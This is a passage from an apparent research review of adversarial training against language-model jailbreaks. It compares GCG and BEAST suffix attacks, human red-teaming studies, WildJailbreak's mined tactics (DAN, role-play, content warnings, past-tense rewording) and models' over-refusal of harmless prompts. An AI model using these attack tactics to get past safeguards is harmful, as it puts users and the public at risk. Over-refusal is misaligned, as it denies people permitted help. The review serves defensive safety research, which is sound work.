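The relation was strong on all five models when testing used the same attack as training. Against BEAST it was moderate on three models and weak on Mistral and Llama 3, where the ratio accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well to others. But when they trained Vicuna and Qwen on BEAST suffixes instead, the correlations for GCG, now the unseen attack, were 0.91 and 0.88.

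### Is it really a square root?

A high correlation doesn't establish the exponent, because attack success should rise with the test length and fall with the training length under many formulas. Every ratio above 1.1 also comes from models trained on five-token suffixes, so those models strongly influence the result.

The individual success rates are more informative. The table includes a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, which Fu and colleagues tested separately.

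| Model and attack | Training length | 5 tokens at test | 20 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, GCG | none | 92% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Vicuna 13B, GCG | 5 | 11% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 68% |
| Vicuna 13B, GCG | 20 | 12% | 11% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 20 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 30 | 11% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, BEAST | 20 | 11% | 11% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
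| Mistral 7B, BEAST | 30 | 12% | 19% | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 20 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 30 | 11% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

On Vicuna 13B, the results are clearly inconsistent with a simple proportion. When test suffixes were four times as long as the training suffixes, attacks succeeded 30% of the time after training on 5 tokens but only 6% of the time after training on 20. The square-root ratio fits the results better. It is the same for 5-token attacks after 5-token training as for 80-token attacks after 20-token training, and these attacks succeeded 11% and 6% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 requests.

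After training on 20-token suffixes, however, attack success didn't rise with test length, so an even weaker dependence on length would also fit. The constants also matter, since against 100-token suffixes, training on 5-token suffixes left attack success at 70% and training on 20-token suffixes left it at 8%, though both training lengths are within a factor of two of $\sqrt{100}$.

Llama 3 shows the opposite of the predicted pattern. After training on 30-token suffixes, it was more vulnerable to 5-token attacks (11%) than to 120-token ones (1%). Cai and colleagues' image classifiers similarly lost their resistance to weak attacks while training on stronger ones. Training Mistral on longer suffixes also made it less robust to BEAST at all eight test lengths. Each figure probably comes from one training run, so these results need replicating, but they are a reason to mix lengths. Every run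 trained on a single suffix length, so the experiments didn't test a random mixture of short and long suffixes.

### The cost to ordinary answers

Fu and colleagues measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. After adversarial training, the rates were close to or above 50%, which they describe as comparable to Davinci003. By the same measure, Fu and Wang found rates of 77% to 91% for the same or closely related models without that training, so a model that ended near 50% had become considerably less useful.

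This measure doesn't show how often the models refused harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Because the training data paired odd-looking suffixes only with harmful requests, a model could learn to refuse anything that ends in gibberish, and a 20-token suffix may be long enough to teach that. This shortcut would explain why the length of the test suffix stopped mattering. Testing the models on harmless questions with random strings attached would help show whether this happened.

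### How weak a training attack can be

Before adversarial training, short suffixes succeeded against Vicuna 13B almost as often as long ones, 92% of the time at 5 tokens and 98% at 120. By Gupta and colleagues' measure of hardness, both would count as very hard. Long suffixes succeeded much more often than short ones only after the model had trained on 5-token suffixes. These results suggest that once an attack reliably beats the current model, training on a stronger version may add little. They don't support filling a training set with jailbreaks that rarely work.

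Anwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in small nonlinear transformers that did regression from 40 examples. Training with three corrupted examples per prompt gave significant protection against seven. Training on corrupted labels made models only modestly better at resisting corrupted inputs. Longer prompts helped when the number of corrupted examples stayed fixed, but not when their share of the prompt stayed fixed. A developer comparing suffix lengths should therefore also consider the length of the request.

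Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found limits to this kind of generalisation in experiments mostly on text classifiers. Training on GCG protected models against a stronger version of GCG and against BEAST. Training on random-token suffixes was less useful, lowering GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and helping larger ones less. This suggests that training on short suffixes may be enough, but that the suffixes probably have to be optimised.

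Moving the attack string also weakened the protection. When Howe and colleagues inserted it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably, even though they used the same search method to find the same kind of string.

Role-play and translation attacks differ from suffix attacks far more than prefix attacks do, and neither has a natural length to put into the formula. The theorem gives no reason to expect that training on suffixes of any length will protect against them. Fu and colleagues suggest using several attacks in training, and the computing time saved by using shorter suffixes could go toward the other attacks.

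## Attacks written by human red teams

Human red teamers can abandon a format when it stops working, whereas attack generators work within a preset one, such as a short question or a fixed-length suffix. Red teamers can also judge for themselves whether a reply is harmful. But they are slow and expensive, and they tend to repeat whatever worked last time.

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers ran the main controlled experiments on training with human-written attacks, using classifiers and question-answering models rather than modern chatbots. The models are obsolete, but the experiments have the equal-sized comparison groups that many jailbreak studies lack.

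### What 324 crowdworkers found

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the largest early collections of attacks, for which 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make Anthropic's AI assistants misbehave. The workers held open-ended conversations, mostly of one to four turns, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two possible replies.

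The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them. Some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for a particular group, beginning with a given letter, and changing the group and the letter. The attacks are therefore less varied than their number suggests. Clustered selection would probably keep only a few of these near-copies.

Ganguli and colleagues mapped the conversations by their embeddings to see what the workers had tried. The clusters mostly reflected subject and included offensive language, violence, 916 attempts to obtain personal information, and smaller groups about animal abuse and subtle misinformation. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language.

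The almost 39,000 human attacks included no requests for harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on Python. They also lacked role-play attacks, which are now one of the best-known families of jailbreak. Anthropic's own researchers had found such attacks informally, for example by asking a model to enter "4chan mode".

The workers attacked four types of model without knowing which one they faced. A plain language model and one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless were about equally easy to attack. The hardest to attack used rejection sampling, in which the system writes 16 replies and a second model, called a preference model, picks the least harmful. It often avoided harm by being evasive. Models trained by reinforcement learning to score well on the preference model became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The trend appeared in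 the preference model's scores but not in the workers' own ratings of their success.

This is good evidence about which attacks people find, but weaker evidence about the effect of training on them. The preference model was trained on 17,739 of the attacks, so both of the more resistant model types depended on red-team data. Ganguli and colleagues did not train comparison versions on an equal amount of ordinary data, and the test attacks came from the same kind of worker, given the same instructions, as the training attacks.

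### How instructions shape the pool

Code attacks may have been missing because the instructions gave some example topics but did not mention code. Ganguli and colleagues considered this possibility but had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the framing of instructions matters. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, subject and the use of examples. They then took five real sets of instructions for people, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For one kind of harm, the least detailed version named physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed asked for instructions for making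 the poison ricin.

This gave 45 sets of instructions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR. Feffer and colleagues then tried the attacks on five models with downloadable weights, either the same as the model that wrote the attacks or different from it. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success |
|---|---|
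| Low, medium, high detail about the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without examples, with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm, with definitions | 18.7%, 15.1% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the kind of harm. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best, with a 22.7% success rate. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as detail increased, perhaps because naming something like ricin triggers refusals. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model's defences.

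The results for examples and definitions are less certain because these features varied only between the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The experiment had no human attackers, so it doesn't show how strongly people would respond to the same changes. It also measured the attacks' success but not their variety. Adding examples might produce more successful attacks that all imitate the examples, which would make the pool worse for training.

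### Questions that fooled a model and questions drawn at random

An experiment shows how payment can narrow the range of examples people write. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. Two groups could test their questions on a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, and earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. The third group wrote questions without a model.

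The workers trying to fool BERT wrote fewer questions of the kinds it handled well. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written about the same passages, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third came from the workers who had no model. They trained each model ten times on each set. For two of the models, the table gives the average percentage of test questions answered exactly right.

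| Test set | BERT, fooling | BERT, random | BERT, ordinary | RoBERTa, fooling | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| BioASQ | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

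Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions but usually reduced it on test sets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions instead. RoBERTa did much better on DROP after adversarial training, but DROP's questions were also written to fool a model.

The comparison between the fooling questions and the random draw is more useful for choosing jailbreaks, because it nearly tests hardest-first selection against a random sample of equal size. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA each did better on all 12 outside test sets when trained on the random draw. Even on new questions that had fooled BERT, the random draw worked about as well as the fooling questions. Many of the randomly drawn questions had also fooled BERT, so the two sets must have overlapped considerably, which suggests that removing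 the easier questions hurt performance.

Narrower coverage could explain this. Questions with the wrong answer marked as correct could also contribute, because they usually appear to fool the model, and reviewers checked only about a fifth of all the questions. Wrong labels are less of a problem for jailbreaks.

Kaushik and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that the advantage Gupta and colleagues found for the hardest jailbreaks would hold if the jailbreaks came from a different source. Kaushik and colleagues studied a different task and much older models, so this doubt needs to be tested on jailbreaks.

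### Repeating the attack after each fix

The workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study attacked models that never changed. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) retrained the target between rounds, as Active Attacks later did with automated attackers. The target was a classifier that flags offensive messages, initially trained on Wikipedia comments.

Workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. After every 1,000 successful messages, Dinan and colleagues retrained the classifier, and the next workers had to fool both the original and the latest version. Average scores fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.60 in the third.

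For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial messages. The adversarial messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive messages after training on each set.

| Test messages | Original classifier | After 3,000 ordinary messages | After 3,000 adversarial messages |
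|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The original classifier scores zero by design, because every adversarial message had to fool it. Training on the adversarial messages clearly helped against similar messages, but it also made the classifier flag more harmless ones. On the Wikipedia comments, its precision fell from 85% to 71%. Since about a tenth of those comments are offensive, the share of harmless comments it flagged must have risen from about 1.6% to 3.8%, compared with about 2.0% after training on ordinary messages. Some of the gain on adversarial messages therefore came from a greater tendency to flag any message.

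Dinan and colleagues then had the workers continue a conversation instead of writing isolated messages. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as a reply to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. The average score against the best classifier rose from 1.60 to 2.89. The true rise may be larger, because the paper's appendix reports that 76.8% of these messages got past the classifier, which would imply a score of about 4.7. Either way, a large gap remained after three rounds of fixing. The classifier had learned to judge messages in isolation, so training on more isolated messages probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

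Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected training data over twenty rounds. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, and they used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers tried to fool a model that Wallace and colleagues updated after every round, a second tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third wrote sentences without a model. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, for a total of 11,000 per group. Researchers wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model.

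For the first four rounds, ordinary sentences made the best training data. By the end, sentences from the group with the updated model were better. A model trained on them was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The group's sentences were also more varied and complex. Sentences from the group with the fixed model gave intermediate results, so part of the benefit came from updating the model.

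This helps explain why a single round did so poorly in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment. A small adversarial set may contain too few ordinary cases, while a large one gathered against a changing model can cover most of the task. But each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. The advantage also shrank when Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same sentences. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors when trained on the adversarial set than when trained on the ordinary one.

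Twenty rounds improved coverage of ten paragraphs but did not make the model noticeably better at the task in general. On two outside test sets with other passages, models trained on any of the three collections did about as well as the starting model.

### Time to find a failure

When attackers adapt to each new version of a model, the time they need to break it can be more informative than the model's score on a fixed list of attacks. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this time in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They trained a filter to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt.

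Contractors first wrote attacks by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Contractors then used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. At each stage, Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary example for each attack they added, so every version of the filter trained on 166,210 examples. The table gives the average time contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

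| Method | Before adversarial training | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

If failures turn up at a steady rate, doubling the time it takes to find one means halving the rate. The filter rejected about the same share of harmless continuations as before (24.5%, compared with 25.5%), so the gain didn't come from rejecting more harmless text. This makes it one of the cleaner results on adversarial training. However, the filter had trained on both kinds of attack, so the result doesn't show how it would handle an unseen family. Training on hand-written attacks and their paraphrases also made the tool-assisted attacks slower, so there was some transfer between the two kinds.

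On ordinary story text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after.

Later that year, Ziegler published a more pessimistic assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He suspected much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. They were also trying, as instructed, to get the lowest injury score they could from the filter while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases, such as an ambiguous hint that someone had been killed the day before.

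A colleague then spent about 40 minutes with the same tool and got the filter to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The contractors' 26-minute figure was the time to find a mild failure, and the filter's training data contained few severe ones. Ziegler suggested paying contractors for the worst failures they could find and retraining after many small batches, so that a trick would soon stop working. Wallace and colleagues' results support frequent retraining, but neither experiment tested whether severe failures make better training examples.

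More recent work uses similar measures for chatbots. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives an example in which one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The talk attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. An average over all subjects would hide this difference, and protection built for one subject evidently does not necessarily extend to others.

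FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI's software built its attacks by recombining parts of known jailbreaks, so a high cost shows resistance to those techniques and their combinations. A person who invents a new technique might pay much less.

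Developers still use people for this kind of testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) used human red-teamers to assess the robustness of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, with support from HackerOne, a company that organises security testing. FAR.AI and government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of the system. A developer who uses human attacks for both training and measuring robustness needs a separate group of attackers for each. If the same people supply both sets, a longer time to failure may mean only that the system has learned their habits, as Ziegler suspected of the injury filter.

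## WildJailbreak: attacks built from real users' tactics

Paid red-teamers work from instructions, which can narrow what they try. Ordinary chatbot users also write jailbreaks for their own reasons, and two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, contain thousands of them. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes WildTeaming, a system that extracts the tactics from these conversations and combines them in new ways. The researchers used it to build WildJailbreak, the dataset Gupta and colleagues drew their hard prompts from.

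### Mining tactics and recombining them

The system works in six steps:

1. Take the single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and keep the prompts that draw a harmful answer from Tulu 2 7B, a model with light safety training. This left about 16,850 prompts.
2. Read about 200 of them and define the tactics they use. The researchers found 35.
3. Have GPT-4 reduce every prompt to its plain request and list its tactics, including any new ones. This gave 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt.
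4. Group the tactics whose definitions have similar embeddings, which produced 5,688 clusters.
5. Pick several tactics at random and have a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using them.
6. Discard rewrites that have drifted from the request or lost their harmful content, using two classifiers.

The less familiar tactics include putting a content warning before the harmful material, hiding it in humour, and blaming the model in advance for not complying. The same analysis found 510 clusters in 666 "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts and 162 in 400 prompts from PAIR, the attack that revises its prompts after each refusal. The larger total for real conversations partly reflects the number of prompts, since the DAN prompts had more clusters per prompt.

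To measure variety, the researchers counted how many different attacks a method could find for the same request. If $A_i$ is the share of requests for which it finds $i$ different successful attacks in 30 tries, the score is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}A_i.$$

A method that always finds one attack and never a second would score 20%. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks, scored 19.4%, PAIR 59.5% and WildTeaming 88.1%, although PAIR was slightly better at finding a single attack. In a smaller test, the score was 65.4% with one random tactic per prompt, 80.5% with four and 79.0% with six, so combining tactics helped the attacker up to about four. The researchers did not vary the number of tactics per prompt in training.

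### Harmful and harmless, plain and disguised

WildJailbreak pairs about 262,000 prompts with responses.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests covering 13 kinds of risk. It also wrote plain harmless requests that sound dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects, such as asking where to download copyright-free books. The researchers borrowed categories from XSTest for these harmless requests. WildTeaming then disguised both kinds, using two to seven tactics per prompt, drawn from the 500 most common clusters.

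GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed refusal for each plain harmful request, and the researchers reused that refusal for the disguised versions of the request. The prompts are therefore more varied than the answers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) argues that repetitive refusals like these may limit the benefit of more varied prompts.

### What each part contributed

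The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model without chat training, on 300,000 ordinary instruction examples from which they had removed refusals. They then repeated the training with 200,000 WildJailbreak examples added, 50,000 of each kind, and in other runs left some kinds out. The comparison labelled "earlier public data" used two collections of human preference data and a set of DAN prompts.

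| Safety data added | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, DAN | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refusals, XSTest harmless | Refusals, disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
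| Disguised only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

Training on all four kinds of examples cut attack success sharply on every test and barely changed over-refusal. General ability also stayed about the same. MMLU went from 49.5% to 49.7% and the MT-Bench conversation score rose from 5.84 to 6.29, while the school mathematics score fell from 35.0% to 33.0%.

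Models trained on the earlier public data did poorly partly because of the responses in that data. The preference collections mark one of two answers as better, but the better one may still be harmful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of attacks. Still, a model trained on DAN prompts as its only safety data complied with 27.3% of the prompts in the DAN test, about twice the rate after training on WildJailbreak.

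Training without the harmless prompts made the model refuse more than half of the disguised harmless ones, much as Gupta and colleagues later found. It also made the model more vulnerable to DAN. When the model was trained only on disguised prompts, DAN succeeded 16.0% of the time if half of them were harmless and 44.3% if all were harmful. A model trained only on harmful disguises probably learns to refuse anything in WildJailbreak's style, and DAN prompts look different enough to get through. When half the disguised prompts are harmless, style no longer predicts whether to refuse, so the model has to attend to the request. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because in another run, training on 2,000 disguised prompts, about half of them harmless, reduced DAN's success rate to 42.0%.

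Most of the selection rules in earlier sections choose among attacks, but here the harmless prompts paired with the attacks changed how well the model resisted jailbreaks from another source.

### More data or more tactics

A second series of runs added 2,000 to 60,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 ordinary ones. Each row of the table compares mixes of the same size, drawn at random.

| Examples added | DAN, plain only | DAN, disguised only | DAN, all four kinds | Direct requests, plain only | Direct requests, disguised only | Direct requests, all four kinds |
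|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 57.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 7.5% | 32.1% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 26.3% | 24.7% | 3.8% | 27.0% | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 56.0% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 3.1% | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| 60,000 | 46.3% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 15.7% | 2.5% |

With no safety data, DAN attacks succeeded 74.7% of the time and direct requests 69.2%, so the first 2,000 mixed examples produced most of the reduction in attack success on both tests. Replacing half the disguised prompts with plain ones weakened resistance to DAN only slightly or not at all, and it greatly improved resistance to direct requests. In the mixed runs, refusals of disguised harmless prompts fell from 8.8% at 2,000 examples to 3.2% at 60,000, and refusals on XSTest stayed below 9%, so increased over-refusal doesn't explain the extra protection.

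Small differences between these runs mean little. The DAN test has 300 prompts, and in the series with the full set of ordinary examples, attacks succeeded on 25.0% of them after adding 120,000 WildJailbreak examples and 14.0% after adding 160,000.

The gains from more data probably owe very little to new tactics, because even the smallest mix should contain nearly all of them. Suppose the researchers drew each of the 500 clusters with equal probability and used 4.5 tactics per prompt on average. In a sample with $m$ disguised harmful prompts, the expected share of clusters that appear at least once is

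$$1-\Big(1-\frac{4.5}{500}\Big)^m.$$

The 2,000-example mix has about 500 such prompts, so about 98.9% of individual tactics would appear in it. There are 124,750 possible pairs of tactics. If a prompt is equally likely to have any number of tactics from two to seven, it contains 9.3 pairs on average, so about 4% of all pairs would appear in the 2,000-example mix and 67% in the 60,000-example mix. These are upper estimates because the model that rewrites the requests sometimes fails to use a tactic it has been given.

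Larger samples thus added new combinations, new harmful requests and more examples of each tactic, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. It also doesn't show whether training on 500 tactics protects a model better than training on 50. To test this, a developer could keep the training set at 10,000 prompts while drawing the tactics from 20, 100 or 500 clusters. Test attacks could come from the other 5,188 clusters, which WildJailbreak doesn't use, after the developer removes any that closely resemble the common ones.

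Combining tactics at random is a way to get variety, but *WildTeaming at Scale* doesn't compare it with core-set selection or any other rule for choosing from the same pool. Later work hasn't made this comparison on WildJailbreak either. Gupta and colleagues ranked WildJailbreak prompts by hardness, and Yin and colleagues ranked them by the size of the refusal cliff. Li and colleagues tested clustering and feature coverage against random selection, but on prompts from TRIDENT.

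Such a comparison would need to evaluate whole sets of attacks. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) simulated 90 cases in which the value of an attack depended on which others a developer had already chosen. Searching for the best set worked better than choosing the attacks with the highest individual scores.

### Whether any of the test attacks were new

None of the original tests measures how the model handles tactics absent from the mined set. WildJailbreak's own test attacks combine one to five tactics from the same 500 clusters used in training. The test is still difficult, because the harmful requests are new and the researchers kept only attacks that had worked on at least one of several weak models.

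DAN comes from a separate collection, but it isn't an unseen family either, because one of the mined examples includes the instruction to "respond as DAN". A third test, JailbreakTrigger, covers 13 types of attack from earlier research. The refusal rate on this test rose from 60.0% without safety data to 86.8% with all four kinds of WildJailbreak data, but the researchers didn't separate the types that match mined tactics from those that don't.

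### Newer tests of the same data

Li and colleagues trained two more recent models on WildJailbreak and tested them on newer collections of jailbreaks. They used the same settings to train on data from *TRIDENT*. To build TRIDENT-Core, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) had language models play thousands of invented characters and write harmful requests in their voices. For TRIDENT-Edge, they disguised the requests with six jailbreak methods, including ciphers, the past tense and translation into less common languages, and kept disguised requests that got past Llama 3.1 8B.

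The last two columns of the table average refusals over five sets of harmless prompts.

| Training data | S-Eval jailbreaks, Llama | S-Eval jailbreaks, Qwen | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, Llama | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, Qwen | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 23.3% | 24.8% | 14.9% | 12.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 32.1% | 27.6% | 33.1% | 10.7% | 36.8% | 33.2% |
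| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 10.0% | 11.6% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 47.8% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 8.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 52.1% | 35.4% |

After training on all of WildJailbreak, both models still gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of S-Eval's jailbreaks. The original model failed on only 1.7% of WildJailbreak's own test. The two figures come from different models and judges, so they aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that much of the protection was specific to WildJailbreak's style.

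The Qwen results are more surprising. Jailbreaks succeeded less than half as often after training on TRIDENT-Core, which has no added jailbreak methods, as after training on a WildJailbreak sample of equal size, and over-refusal was only two points higher. TRIDENT-Edge, which uses six jailbreak methods, did slightly worse than TRIDENT-Core on both jailbreak tests, so the variety of methods was evidently not the main reason the datasets' results differed.

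Two other differences could account for the result. Only about half of a random WildJailbreak sample is harmful, so the model trained on roughly 1,200 refusals instead of 2,400. TRIDENT's responses also identify what is harmful in the request and explain the ethical or legal problem, which may teach a model more than a refusal written for a different version of the prompt. Training on each set of prompts with responses from the same model and equal numbers of harmful requests would separate these explanations.

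WildJailbreak's protection against over-refusal was just as uneven. Models trained on the full dataset refused about 6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, whose categories had guided the writing of the training data. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, Llama refused 49% and Qwen 56%. Apparently, models can also fail on kinds of harmless prompts that their training didn't cover, and a developer who checks over-refusal on a single familiar test could miss these failures.

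In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined WildJailbreak with prompts from PAIR, from PAP, which uses persuasion, and from GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates. After filtering, their dataset had 80,426 examples, including 15,050 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 7,713 from the other three methods. They trained models to summarise the answer they would give, check the summary against safety policies, and only then reply. This makes the disguise less important, since the harm is usually plain in the summary. They found that 500 randomly chosen examples worked about as well as the whole dataset, so a selection rule could do little better than random choice with this kind of training.

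WildJailbreak also lacks attacks that span several messages, because the researchers mined only single-message conversations. Zheng and colleagues used its training prompts as their source of safety data and treated its test set as similar to the training data. They instead used X-Teaming, a multi-message attack, to measure safety against an adaptive attacker.

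## A few examples of each new attack family

When developers find that their training data lacks an attack family, as WildJailbreak lacks multi-message attacks, they can collect a few examples and train on those. Experiments show that this works well against the family in the examples. It is less clear whether it helps against other families, because most of the experiments didn't test this.

### Closing the past-tense gap

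Putting a harmful request in the past tense is one of the simplest known jailbreaks. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%, and a single rewording was enough for 57% of the requests. On R2D2, a model adversarially trained on GCG suffixes, the rate rose from 23% to 98%, so training on one attack family had given it little or no protection against this one.

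They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on the other 50. Every run used the same number of rewordings, but the number of ordinary conversations mixed in varied. The conversation counts in the table are calculated from the published proportions.

| Past-tense share of the data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
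|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

With the 2% mix, attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three, so general caution can't explain most of the improvement. The 5% mix stopped the remaining attacks but added another 16 points of over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve this trade-off.

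The experiment doesn't show how few examples would be enough, because every run used all 394. With 50 test requests, zero successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The harmless test requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so a model that had learned to refuse historical questions, such as how medieval armies made gunpowder, could still have scored well.

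Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test the retrained versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on future-tense rewordings, which had succeeded for 25% of requests on the original model. Doing so would have tested whether the protection transfers to a neighbouring family. They suspect that refusals carry over between languages because a model represents the same idea similarly in each, whereas it has to represent different tenses differently. If so, a developer can't judge from the wording alone how far a new example's protection will extend. Refusals don't reliably carry over between languages either, since Markasserithodi and colleagues found that training on English attacks slightly weakened refusals of translated requests.

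### Gaps with no common technique

Some gaps don't belong to any obvious family. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started from 100 harmful questions and used language models to write about 1,000 related questions for each. The researchers never asked the models for jailbreaks, and the results read like ordinary questions. The table covers three models that refused all 100 originals. Its middle columns give the share of originals for which at least 1, 10 or 100 of the related questions got a harmful answer.

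| Model | At least 1 | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average successes per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 50% | 2% | 19 |
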